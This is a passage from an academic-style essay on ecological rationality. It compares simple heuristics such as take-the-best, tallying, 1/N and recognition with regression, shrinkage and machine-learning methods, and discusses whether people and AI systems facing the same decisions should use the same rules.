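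In 1975, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth expected equal weights to succeed when the cues explain at most half of the variation in the outcome, when there are at most ten observations per cue, and when the cues are correlated. The five-cue example meets none of these conditions at its crossing point, where there are 16 observations per cue. Equal weights still do as well as estimated weights there because the true weights are fairly similar.

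### Take-the-best against general learning algorithms

Ordinary regression is a weak competitor when data are scarce, so the psychologists Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, tested take-the-best against general-purpose learning algorithms. They used the original task of judging which of two German cities is larger, with 83 cities and nine yes/no cues. They assumed that the learner knows the value of every cue for every city, so they did not test what an agent can do when it has never heard of one of the cities.

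Two of the rivals store past examples and judge a new pair by its similarity to them. The third is a decision-tree program called C4.5, and the fourth is a small neural network with nine inputs, two hidden units and one output. Chater and colleagues trained the network with backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors. They gave each algorithm a portion of the 6,806 possible comparisons and measured its accuracy on all of them.

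Take-the-best was more accurate than the other algorithms when they had all been trained on few comparisons, and its accuracy was close to theirs when they had been trained on most of them. Chater and colleagues concluded that the task is a poor way to tell algorithms apart, and that accuracy gives no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as a model of how people judge.

Henry Brighton replied in 2006 that their test favoured the more flexible algorithms because it included the comparisons the algorithms had trained on. An algorithm that stores every example can often answer a familiar comparison by looking it up. When Brighton tested the algorithms only on new data, take-the-best was more accurate than all its rivals at every sample size.

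In *The bias bias*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) later repeated the comparison with other competing methods, including logistic regression, a decision-tree method, a single-layer neural network and a support vector machine. They trained each method on comparisons within a sample of cities and tested it on comparisons between the remaining cities, using 5,000 random splits for each sample size. Take-the-best made the most accurate predictions at nearly every sample size.

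The reply answers the objection about testing but does not address another result in the 2003 paper. In a footnote, Chater and colleagues cite simulations by Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin in which two other methods beat take-the-best on small samples of the same task. One was ridge regression, which uses all the cues but penalises large weights, and the other was PROBEX, which relies on stored examples. Neither was among the competing methods tested in 2015. Ridge regression accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance, and Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves cite it as an example of how that can help.

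The main problem with complex models is therefore their high variance, and take-the-best is one of several ways to avoid it. This supports the convergence argument's premise of fit, because a system learning from little data should control variance. It weakens the premise of uniqueness, because ridge regression would work as well as a rule that stops at the first cue.

### Why the order of the cues matters

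The number of parameters does not fully explain the success of take-the-best either. Brighton and Gigerenzer show this with a "greedy" version of the rule that differs only in how it orders the cues. Take-the-best calculates each cue's validity over all the pairs that the cue separates. The greedy version picks the first cue the same way but calculates the validity of each later cue only over the pairs that earlier cues left undecided.

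Among the ten invented cities, fast rail has the lowest validity of the four cues. But among the 24 pairs that the airport cue leaves undecided, rail separates 12 and is right every time. The greedy version would therefore move rail from last place to a tie for second. That ranking is based on 12 pairs instead of 24, so another sample of cities could easily change it.

Both versions produce rules of the same form with the same number of parameters, and the greedy one provably fits past data at least as well. Yet take-the-best predicted better in the city task, even though the cues there depend on one another, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.54. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that it succeeds by ignoring these dependencies, because estimating them from few cities adds more error from variance than it removes from bias.

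Take-the-best does not always have this advantage. In an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues and noncompensatory validities, the greedy version did better, although neither version had any bias. So even though take-the-best provably matches the linear rule when weights are noncompensatory, it may not beat other rules when the learner has to estimate the cue order. Take-the-best did better in another artificial environment, where every cue correlated as strongly as possible with the outcome but the cues separated different numbers of pairs. In both environments, almost all of the difference came from variance.

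Brighton and Gigerenzer also cite a theorem that any two methods of prediction are equally accurate when averaged over every possible problem. So a rule that keeps variance low succeeds only where its assumptions are close enough to the truth.

### Investing without estimates

The 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets, has no parameters to estimate and so no variance from sampling. The standard alternative, the economist Harry Markowitz's mean-variance portfolio, gives the best balance of risk and return if the investor knows how the assets behave. In practice the investor has to estimate an average return and a variance for each asset, and a covariance for each pair. That makes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50.

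DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 such models on seven datasets. Every month, each model was used to choose a portfolio for the next month from the past ten years of returns. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on the Sharpe ratio (average return above a safe investment, divided by its variability), the certainty-equivalent return (the safe return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio) or turnover (how much trading the strategy requires).

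According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, 1/N ranked first of the 15 strategies on certainty-equivalent return, second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio. Four models therefore had better Sharpe ratios, and an investor who could have identified them in advance would have done well to use one. Markowitz himself used 1/N for his retirement savings.

With enough data, the mean-variance portfolio would eventually outperform 1/N. Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that this would take about 3,000 months of returns with 25 assets and about 6,000 months with 50. Over those periods of 250 and 500 years, companies and markets would change beyond recognition. A faster computer could fit the 1,325 numbers in less time, but it could not provide the additional returns needed to estimate them accurately.

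Companies face a similar problem when they want to know which past customers are still active. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim used 40 weeks of transactions to fit a statistical model of how often customers buy and when they drop out. They compared it with the rule of thumb that a customer who has bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months, is inactive. The rule correctly classified 83% of an apparel company's customers over the next 40 weeks, and the model 75%. For an airline the figures were 77% and 74%, and for a music retailer both were 77%.

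The period in the rule came from experienced managers, so its low variance depended on years of observation that the statistical model lacked. A beginner who had to find the right period from the same 40 weeks would also have had to estimate a parameter.

### One data point against Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, a much-cited example of a complex model's errors, used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors was related to flu. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries, and on data from 2007 and 2008 the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The system then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. The engineers increased the number of variables to about 160, but from August 2011 to September 2013 the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google shut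 the system down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a heuristic that predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the most recent share reported by the CDC. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. A two-parameter regression that used the same single number, and was updated every week, did about as well as the heuristic.

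Those errors come from the CDC's final, revised figures, however, and a forecaster working at the time would have had only the first release. With first-release figures, which are missing for some summer weeks, the average error was 0.27 for the heuristic, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. The heuristic still beat Google by a wide margin but no longer beat the regression. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, had already found that regressions on earlier CDC reports were more accurate than Google's system, and they regarded its large errors as mostly avoidable.

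Comparing 45 or 160 variables with one makes the case look like stronger evidence about overfitting than it is. In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2021), the economist Jennifer Castle argues that the heuristic forecasts better because it adapts quickly. If the usual share of visits jumps from 2% to 5%, a model built around the old level is wrong by about three points every week until someone refits it. The heuristic is wrong by three points only once, because its next forecast starts from the new level. But it also carries last week's random error into this week's forecast.

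A further result from Katsikopoulos and colleagues supports her. They tried predicting each week's share from the same week a year earlier. That rule is just as simple and has no parameters either, but its average error was 0.73, almost twice Google's. Using the latest figure helped. The equation for bias and variance also assumes that new cases come from the same environment as the sample, which was not true when a new virus arrived in summer. Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that the causes are hard to separate, partly because Google kept its algorithm secret.

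Castle also disputes that large models have to overfit. A statistician who starts with 10,000 candidate variables and 100 observations, and keeps only the variables that pass a significance test at the 0.0001 level, will retain one irrelevant variable on average. Castle also points out that the heuristic cannot keep up with exponential growth. If flu visits doubled every week, its forecast would always be half the true figure. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues proposed an additional rule, the trend-recency heuristic.

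### Saving effort and avoiding variance

An agent may use a simple rule for two separate reasons, to save effort and to lower variance. Brighton and Gigerenzer distinguish computational complexity, the time and memory that a model needs, from model complexity, the range of patterns that it can fit. The two often go together, but not always. Greedy take-the-best needs more computation than the ordinary version but produces rules of the same form. Ridge regression takes about as much computation as ordinary regression and has lower variance. In the 20 datasets, tallying looked up every cue and still predicted better than regression.

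How much effort a rule saves depends on the hardware. Chater and colleagues point out that take-the-best is fast if a system retrieves facts one at a time, since it needs only about a third of the facts. A network that processes its inputs in parallel can weigh all nine cues in one step, and checking them one after another might even slow it down. If its weights were noncompensatory, the network could also make take-the-best's choices in one step, but this would save no effort.

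Chater and colleagues add that brains quickly combine a great deal of information when people understand speech or plan a movement. They suggest that people may use little information mainly when they have to load unfamiliar facts into memory, as in many experiments. If so, the effort argument does not apply to every human decision either.

Variance depends on the rule, the environment and the number of observations, so a person and a computer that learn from the same few cases have the same reason to avoid estimating too much. The computer need not look up fewer facts to control variance, however, since it can penalise large weights instead.

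## The same environment for different agents

The premise of a shared environment is that an AI system and a person facing the same decision have the same cues and equally few cases to learn from. How plausible this is depends on what counts as an environment.

### The environment as an agent experiences it

Chater, Felin and colleagues (2017) debate in *Mind, rationality, and cognition* whether theories of rationality assume an observer who sees everything. Gigerenzer, one of the contributors, replies that his theory does not, because it concerns the *Umwelt*, the world as people experience it. His description of this world as three-dimensional applies to people, who can move left and right, forwards and backwards, and up and down, but not to a program that receives rows of a table and cannot move in any of these ways.

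He lists four limits on what an agent can experience. It lacks some senses, as people lack a sense for magnetic fields. Each sense it has covers a limited range, and within that range it misses small differences. Because its attention and lifespan are finite, it learns from small samples. A computer can differ from a person on all four, and its sample size may differ by a factor of thousands.

In the same debate, Samuel Nordli, Todd and Gigerenzer argue that heuristics are specific to a species because each species has its own cues. *Leptothorax albipennis* ants, for example, cannot directly measure the size of a possible nest site. An ant lays a scent trail of fixed length on one pass through the site, then walks a fixed distance on a second. The more often it crosses its own trail, the smaller the site.

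They still expect some overlap between species, but they regard it as an open empirical question whether two species with the same goal in similarly structured surroundings pursue it in the same way. In animals from worms to humans, for example, neurons that release dopamine fire when the animal encounters a reward, although the cues that trigger them differ. They expect overlap because natural selection has shaped every living forager. That reason doesn't apply to a machine whose designers choose its objective, so an argument for overlap between people and AI systems needs other grounds.

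An agent can lose more accuracy by missing a cue than by choosing the wrong rule. If someone judges the ten invented cities without knowing which have airports, take-the-best starts with the football club and gets 30 pairs right and 9 wrong, with 6 ties. If half of the guesses on ties are right, that makes 33 of the 45 pairs, down from 40 with the airport cue. Tallying drops from 36 to 32. Choosing take-the-best over tallying therefore gains four pairs for an agent who knows all four cues, but only one for an agent who judges the same cities without the airport cue.

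### Who chooses the cues

Felin and Koenderink object that the environment does not give an agent a ready-made set of cues. In the city-size task, the programme's best-known experiment, researchers choose the cues beforehand, and anyone can look up the right answer. Outside the laboratory, an agent could notice an indefinite number of things, and nothing marks which of them are evidence.

Felin and Koenderink use the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which the decisive clue is a dog that did not bark. No measure of loudness, size or frequency would pick out this cue. Holmes notices it because he is considering who might have come in at night, and the dog would have kept quiet only for someone it knew. Felin and Koenderink also describe experiments in which Alfred Yarbus tracked viewers' eyes as they looked at a painting of a man returning unexpectedly to his family. What the viewers looked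 at depended on whether Yarbus had asked them about the family's wealth, the ages of the people in the painting or how long the visitor had been away.

They take their alternative from Uexküll, who held that an animal perceives through a *Suchbild*, or search image, of what it is looking for. Many frogs will not recognise a fly directly in front of them unless it moves. In the 2017 debate, Felin, Koenderink and Joachim Krueger object that ecological rationality has no theory of why an organism attends to some cues and ignores others. A rule such as "search through cues in order of validity" applies only after the organism has singled out which cues to attend to.

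The objection doesn't affect the results on dominance and noncompensatory weights, which hold for whatever cues an agent has. Felin and Koenderink accept that heuristics can work well where the cues are given, and they present their argument as a limit on the programme, not a refutation. But their argument weakens the premise that different agents share an environment. If what an agent notices depends on what it is looking for, a person and an AI system in the same place won't have the same cues.

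In most comparisons between heuristics and learning algorithms, the researcher gives both the same cues. The neural network that Chater, Oaksford and colleagues trained on German cities received the nine yes/no facts that Gigerenzer and Goldstein had chosen for take-the-best, so it did not have to discover that football clubs are a useful cue. People also chose the features for the Tetris programs.

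When nobody prepares the cues, a machine may lack one that a person has. In *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, Fu and Sridharan (2026) describe an assistant that someone asks to put a fruit on the table in a kitchen with apples, oranges and bananas. Someone who lives there would know what the speaker usually eats in the afternoon, but a model that has only the sentence and the scene would not. Their assistant keeps a short history of each user's choices and generalises from it, so that regularly choosing oranges counts as a preference for fruit. It then scores the candidates by how well they fit the words, what has come up in the session and the user's habits. In a simulated home it did better than systems built on large language models. It also contains a logical reasoner and a language model, so its performance can't be attributed to the heuristics alone.

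### Cases, goals and other agents

An AI system may have learned from far more cases than a person, even when both use the same cues. In the example with five uncorrelated cues, that difference alone is enough to make regression the better method. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found a similar reversal in real data on house prices, one of the 20 datasets on which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had tested heuristics. Take-the-best predicted better than linear regression with 20 training cases but worse with 100.

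An assistant can also have less information than a person. It has no history with a new user, while the user's relative has years of it. How scarce information is depends on the decision and on what the agent has observed.

Goals also matter, because a rule that suits one purpose can fail at a similar one. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) reports a test in which researchers compared forecasting flu by repeating the latest known figure with four fitted models: a neural network designed for sequences, two linear models that penalise large weights, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. None of the models beat the simple rule one to two weeks ahead, but the neural network was best three to four weeks ahead. A clinic that wants to know about this week and a hospital planning next month's shifts should therefore use different methods, even with the same data.

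Some goals may not depend on the task at hand. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to think of intelligence apart from an agent's limits, strategies and aims. Human learning relies on curiosity, on following other people's gaze and on wanting to cooperate and imitate. She added that it would be hasty to treat these as quirks of human design, since any generally intelligent system might need something like them. If they do, the goals of people and advanced AI systems would overlap more than their different origins suggest.

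The fourth difference is whether other agents react. In the 2017 debate, the psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes benign environments from hostile ones. A benign environment has useful cues and nobody who exploits the people relying on them. It becomes hostile when other agents learn which simple cues people respond to and arrange those cues to their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarkets do.

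The harm this does depends on the rule and on which cue someone can fake. Suppose that J, the smallest of the ten cities, falsely advertises an airport. Take-the-best then ranks J above six larger cities, because it checks for an airport first and none of the six has one. Tallying ranks J above only one of them and ties it with two others. If J fakes a fast railway station instead, each rule ranks it above one larger city. Relying on the most valid cue is riskier when that cue is easy to fake.

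How well a rule works in a hostile environment can also depend on how many agents use it. Many copies of one AI system have the same cue order, so a seller who finds a trick that fools one copy can use it on all of them. Human shoppers differ from one another, which gives them some protection. So the same heuristic could be a good choice for one person and a bad one for a system that makes a million purchases.

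### Heuristics as the limit of Bayesian regression

An AI system that has the same cues, cases and goals as a person, and that nobody exploits, can still start from different assumptions. A prior is what a learner assumes about a problem before it sees that problem's data, and Bayesian inference weights the prior and the data by how informative each is. Parpart and colleagues argue that simple heuristics are Bayesian inference with priors so strong that the data hardly matter.

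They begin with ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared prediction errors) + θ(w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>² + … + w<sub>k</sub>²).

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights closer to zero. In Bayesian terms, the learner's prior is that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance η², and a narrower curve is a stronger prior. θ equals the noise variance divided by η².

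Parpart and colleagues derive tallying by also assuming that the learner already knows the direction of each cue, for instance that an airport never counts against a city being large. This cuts the bell curve in half and leaves only weights with the right sign. They then shrink η towards zero. All the weights shrink too, but in the limit each weight divided by η has the same expected value, √(2/π) or about 0.80. Only the ratios between the weights affect a choice, and in the limit these are all 1, so the learner adds up the cues with equal weights, whatever the training data were.

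Take-the-best needs a second model. This model makes one copy of the outcome for each cue and uses every cue to predict every copy. The prior penalises only the "cross-weights", which connect a cue to another cue's copy. With an infinitely strong penalty, the prediction for each copy depends only on its own cue, and that cue's weight is a linear transformation of its validity. The model then chooses according to the copy with the largest prediction, which belongs to the most valid cue that tells the options apart.

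The second derivation is less complete than the first because it explains why take-the-best ignores correlations between cues but not why it decides on a single cue. With an infinitely strong penalty, the prior makes the learner ignore these correlations, but the learner relies on one cue only because of a separate rule to follow the largest prediction. If the model instead counts how many predictions favour each option, the same prior leads to tallying.

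Both constructions place the heuristics at one end of a continuum and regression at the other. Models in between were the most accurate on all 20 datasets, and in the first construction this held at every training sample size. Parpart and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the less-is-more claim is false, because a learner can do better by giving some information little weight than by ignoring it.

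They also found that regression beat tallying when the models were given the directions of the cues, but heuristics could come out ahead again when the models had to learn the directions from the data. Part of the heuristics' advantage over regression therefore comes from not having to estimate those directions, and a learner that already knows them gains much less from equal weights.

Parpart and colleagues found the best strength for the prior by measuring accuracy on the test comparisons at each strength, but a learner with 20 cases doesn't have those test results. They also set aside limits on computation. They leave open whether the brain uses heuristics because the intermediate models are too demanding, or uses something like those models and only appears to use heuristics. Ridge regression takes little computation for a computer, so the first possibility gives it little reason to strengthen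 the prior all the way to tallying.

### What a good prior is worth

The five-cue example shows the size of the advantage. Its true weights are 0.65, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35, which average 0.50. Five weights with a fixed average can differ from it in four independent directions, because the fifth difference follows from the other four. The squared differences add up to 0.05, or 0.0125 per direction.

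With n observations, the data give an estimate in each direction with a variance of about 1/n. Suppose the learner correctly assumes that departures from equal weights have a variance of 0.0125, or 1/80. The best compromise between the data and this assumption treats the assumption as 80 extra observations of equal weights, so it keeps the fraction n/(n + 80) of each estimated departure.

At 40 observations the fraction is 40/120, or one third. If the estimated weights are 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.25, with an average of 0.50, the learner moves each two thirds of the way to the average and gets 0.60, 0.53, 0.47, 0.48 and 0.42. The remaining error is 1/(n + 80) in each of the four directions, plus 1/n for the average weight, which the learner estimates without shrinkage. The total is

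1/n + 4/(n + 80).

| Observations (n) | Fully estimated weights | Equal weights | Shrinkage with the right prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 40 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.058 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.005 |

Shrinkage is the best of the three at every sample size, as Parpart and colleagues' argument implies. As the sample grows, it moves gradually from nearly equal weights towards something close to regression, so the learner never has to decide when to switch. Tallying is the rule a learner would use if their prior carried as much weight as infinitely many observations.

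All these errors add to noise with a variance of 1. At 40 observations, the total error is 1.058 with shrinkage and 1.075 with equal weights, a difference of less than 2%. An AI system that shrinks its estimates correctly and a person who counts cues would predict almost equally well, using different procedures.

Shrinkage keeps its advantage only if the prior is roughly right. Suppose the learner assumes the reverse order, with the first cue weakest at 0.35 and the fifth strongest at 0.65, and is as confident in this prior as before. At 40 observations, its prediction error exceeds the noise by 0.125, the same as for a learner with no prior and far more than for equal weights. At 80 observations, it does worse than both.

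Smaller mistakes do less damage. If the learner is right that the weights cluster around their average but wrong about how tightly, it still beats equal weights at 40 observations unless it assumes a variance more than four times too large. But it can't easily work out the right amount of shrinkage from the same 40 observations. The best-known formula for this, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, adds about 0.09 here, which is better than regression but worse than counting the cues as equal.

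So the Bayesian learner's advantage comes from its prior knowledge. People have prior knowledge too. A traveller who guesses that a city with an airport is large did not learn this from the dozen cities in an experiment. Two learners with different priors who see the same 40 cases are in effect learning from different amounts of evidence, so the premise that they share an environment must also cover what they already know.

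### Priors from other problems

A machine can acquire a prior by training on other problems first. Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and their colleagues trained TabPFN, a neural network they presented in *Nature* in 2025, on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table with some of the answers missing, it fills them in without further training. In effect it approximates Bayesian inference, with the artificial tables as its prior.

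Hollmann and his colleagues reported that their system predicted more accurately than the strongest earlier methods, including carefully tuned combinations of decision trees, on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. This is good evidence that a system can bring a useful prior to a small dataset, but weaker evidence about heuristics, because the system was compared with other machine-learning methods and not with take-the-best or tallying. A table of several thousand rows is also large compared with the city task.

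A pretrained system needs fewer cases of its own, so it has somewhat less need for simple rules. But its prior comes from the tables its makers trained it on. If the new table resembles those, the system behaves like the learner in the last column above. Otherwise, it may behave like the learner that had the order of the cues backwards.

### The stable-world principle

Defenders of ecological rationality reply that such comparisons leave out the hardest decisions, those in which an agent does not know what could happen. Fu and Sridharan object that Parpart and colleagues examine only some basic heuristics, in simple problems, under strong assumptions about which states and outcomes are possible. They argue that when an agent lacks this knowledge, the optimal solution is ill-defined and probability estimates may stop being meaningful.

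Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. He expects complex algorithms to do well in chess and Go, whose rules do not change. He finds that simple algorithms with a few cues typically match complex ones, using less data, in predicting whether an offender will commit another crime or how a family in difficulty will fare.

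He gives the example of a parent choosing between letting a child swim in a river and letting the child climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, a dozen have fallen from trees and one has had an accident in the river. Yesterday a neighbour reported that a crocodile had eaten her child in the river. One more accident barely changes the record, and by that count the river still looks safer. Any sensible parent would still choose the trees, because the crocodile suggests that the river is now more dangerous than the record shows.

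A Bayesian could agree with the parent, because a model that allows for rivers to change would give the latest report far more weight than the old record. But someone has to build that possibility into the model, and Gigerenzer argues that in an uncertain world nobody can list all the possible changes beforehand. The dispute is over how often a modeller can foresee the kind of change without foreseeing the specific change, as when a model that allows for animals moving into rivers can account for crocodiles.

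He also separates two kinds of test. In out-of-sample prediction, a researcher repeatedly draws training and test cases from the same population. In out-of-population prediction, the test cases come from circumstances that may have changed, as in forecasting. The distinction is useful, but it limits what some of his own evidence shows. The 5,000 random splits of German cities, on which take-the-best did so well, were out-of-sample tests, and so were the trials on the 20 datasets. These tests show that heuristics cope with scarce data, but not that they cope with change.

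The five-cue example can separate the two. Suppose three learners have each seen 1,000 observations, and then the world changes. In one version the cues swap importance, so the weights now run from 0.35 up to 0.65. In the other, only the fifth cue changes, now counting against an option as strongly as it used to count in favour. The table gives the error each learner adds to the noise in new cases.

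| Method, after 1,000 old observations | No change | Order of the weights reversed | Fifth cue changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully estimated weights | 0.005 | 0.205 | 0.495 |
| Shrinkage with the old prior | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.510 |
| Equal weights | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.751 |

When the weights trade places, equal weights lose no accuracy because they never depended on the order. The other two methods lose accuracy because they learned the old order precisely. When the fifth cue changes sign, equal weights do worst because they had given that cue more influence than it deserved. A simple rule is robust to changes in what it ignores, but not especially robust to changes in what it assumes. Gigerenzer's principle holds for the first kind of change, but a person who relies on tallying would still need to notice when a cue changes sign.

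The flu forecasts, in which different methods did best at different horizons, do not fit the principle easily. More can change in four weeks than in one, so a simple rule should do better relative to other methods as the horizon lengthens. In that test it did relatively worse, and the neural network did best at three to four weeks. Gigerenzer attributes this to the latest figure being useful only while it is recent. That seems right, but it means the rule's success depended on how quickly flu figures change, not simply on whether the world was stable.

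Doctors face this problem when they use a system on patients unlike those in its training data. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* argues that common ways of deploying AI in medicine assume a stable world and a task with a single best answer, while diagnosis often rests on incomplete information and on judgement. The population may also shift after a hospital installs the system, for example when it starts to take patients from another district. The doctor and the system then assess the same patient after learning from different past cases.

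*Embodied and embedded ecological rationality* holds that judging whether an animal behaves rationally requires considering its evolved structure, its current environment and, if different, the environments in which its ancestors evolved. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of the ancestral environment is its training data. A system trained on last decade's house sales and a buyer who grew up in the neighbourhood may judge the same house by the same cues, but the rule that suits each of them still depends on how far the present market resembles the one they learned from.

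## Heuristics that depend on hardware and heuristics that do not

A rule can be the best one for a machine only if the machine can run it. Gigerenzer counts minimax, along with 1/N and tallying, among the heuristics that need only calculation. Minimax chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one summer job pays between $2,000 and $6,000, depending on tips, and another always pays $3,000. A person and a spreadsheet using minimax will both choose the second job.

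An embodied heuristic needs a particular body. Gigerenzer's main example is the gaze heuristic, with which people and some animals intercept moving objects, but the ant that measures a nest site by crossing its own scent trail is a simpler case. If the ant's two walks have lengths L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> and the site has area A, the second path crosses the first about

2L<sub>1</sub>L<sub>2</sub> / (πA)

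times. Halving the area should therefore double the crossings, and the measured increase was 1.96 times. To use the rule, the ant has to walk around, leave a scent, smell its own trail and remember a count.

A programmer can put this formula into a computer, but the computer has no crossings to count. An engineer could build a robot that draws a line of ink and counts how often it crosses the line, but a robot with a laser scanner could measure the floor directly and would not need the method. So a machine may be able to run a heuristic even when doing so would serve no purpose, and this is also true of the rules that need only arithmetic.

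### A cue inside the agent

The recognition heuristic needs no limbs and can be written in one line of code, but it works only for an agent that has not heard of some of the objects it is comparing, and these must tend to be the lower-ranking ones. Goldstein and Gigerenzer define it in *Models of Ecological Rationality* for choices between two objects. If you recognise only one, infer that it ranks higher. They asked a few Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all the Germans. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

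The rule works because newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones, so people are more likely to have heard of them. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure its accuracy by the recognition validity α. Among pairs in which a person recognises only one object, α is the share in which that object ranks higher. Cue validity is defined in the same way, but unlike a cue such as whether a city has an airport, recognition also depends on the person's past.

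Suppose that a test asks about every pair among N objects and that the test taker recognises n of them. When they recognise neither object they guess, and when they recognise both they use whatever else they know, which gives the right answer with probability β, the knowledge validity. The expected share of correct answers is

f(n) = (2n(N − n)α + (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)β) / (N(N − 1)).

The three terms of the sum cover pairs with one recognised object, none and two. Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate the formula with three sisters in Paris who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none of the cities, the middle sister of 50 and the eldest of all 100. The table uses the values Goldstein and Gigerenzer assume, 0.8 for α and 0.6 for β.

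| Cities recognised | Pairs decided by recognition | Pairs decided by other knowledge | Pairs guessed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 190 | 3,160 | 60.1% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 67.6% |
| 60 | 2,400 | 1,770 | 780 | 68.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 60.0% |

The middle sister beats the eldest by almost eight points, and someone who recognises only 20 cities does as well as someone who recognises them all. This less-is-more effect occurs whenever α is greater than β. For example, a person who recognises 99 of the 100 cities loses about 20 correct answers by learning the last name. Recognition used to decide the 99 pairs that include that city, with 80% accuracy. Those pairs now depend on other knowledge, with 60% accuracy, and no other pair changes.

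The formula holds α and β constant, but real learning changes both. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore simulated a program that learned the names of 83 German cities, starting with those American students were most likely to know. When the program also learned two useful facts about each city and used take-the-best, it still did worse with all 83 cities than with 23. With nine facts per city, this drop nearly disappeared, although the program still scored higher at 24 earlier points than at the end.

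People also do not always guess at random when they recognise neither object. Dimase (2019), in *Heuristics in Judgment Tasks with Unrecognized Elements*, re-analysed the answers of 123 people in Buenos Aires who recognised none of the chess players on a list. These participants still estimated the players' nationality and strength better than chance, probably because they associated surname endings such as *-ov* with Russia and Russia with chess.

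Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested whether people follow the rule by giving 22 students in Chicago every pair among the 25 or 30 largest German cities. When students recognised only one city of a pair, they chose it as the larger 90% of the time on average. This fits the heuristic, but it would also fit a student who considered several facts, most of which favoured the city they knew. Wild Norway rats seem to use a similar rule. Rats that fell ill after eating two new foods later avoided the one they had not smelled on another rat's breath. But rats and people both forget, so the similarity doesn't show that the rule would suit a machine that doesn't forget.

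### How forgetting helps

An agent that never forgets a name will sooner or later recognise every option and lose the use of the heuristic. In 2005 Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig asked whether human forgetting prevents this. Schooler, Hertwig and Herzog (2012), in *How Smart Forgetting Helps Heuristic Inference*, describe the simulation, which uses ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and thought. If someone came across a city's name at times t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>, …, t<sub>n</sub> ago, the basic strength of the memory in ACT-R is

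B = ln(t<sub>1</sub><sup>d</sup> + t<sub>2</sub><sup>d</sup> + … + t<sub>n</sub><sup>d</sup>),

where d is zero or negative and sets the speed of forgetting. When d is 0, each encounter adds 1 however old it is. When d is −0.5, the usual value in models of people, an encounter one day ago adds 1 and an encounter 100 days ago adds 0.1, so ten old encounters count as much as one from yesterday.

Schooler and Hertwig gave the model artificial experience that matched how often an American newspaper mentioned each German city. When they tested it on pairs of cities, it chose the recognised city if it recognised only one, and guessed otherwise. With no forgetting, it got 56% of the pairs right. It did best, at 63.3%, when the decay parameter d was −0.34, and got 61.3% at the usual value. Any value between −0.13 and −0.56 gave more than 60%, so the benefit does not depend on a precise rate of forgetting.

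Most of the improvement comes from using the heuristic more often. A model recognises nearly every city if it forgets little and almost none if it forgets a great deal, so the share of pairs with exactly one recognised city is highest in between, at a d of −0.28. Forgetting also tends to make the heuristic more accurate where it applies, because the names the model still recognises are those the newspaper mentions most.

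Forgetting may suit both the heuristic and the environment. Schooler and colleagues cite a study of *New York Times* headlines in which a word became less likely to appear the longer it had been absent, much as people become less likely to remember a name. They point out that a word processor relies on the same pattern when it lists only recently opened files. So designers can build a machine that forgets if forgetting helps it work.

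Forgetting would not be the best way for a machine to judge the size of cities, however. Schooler and colleagues assume that people cannot read the strength of their own memories and notice only whether a name comes back and how quickly. If both names come back, a person can choose the one that came back faster, which is the fluency heuristic. In the simulations it did better than the recognition heuristic, which ignores differences in speed.

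A program with an index of its texts can count how often each city appears. Suppose that choosing the city with more mentions is right in 80% of the 2,500 pairs that the middle sister decided by recognition and in 60% of the others. The program would then get 70.1% of all pairs right, more than any of the sisters, although it recognizes every city. It relies on the same regularity as the recognition heuristic, that large cities get more mentions, but it doesn't use the heuristic itself. A program that has stored the cities' populations has a β close to 1 and needs neither the heuristic nor the counts.

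### When thinking has a price

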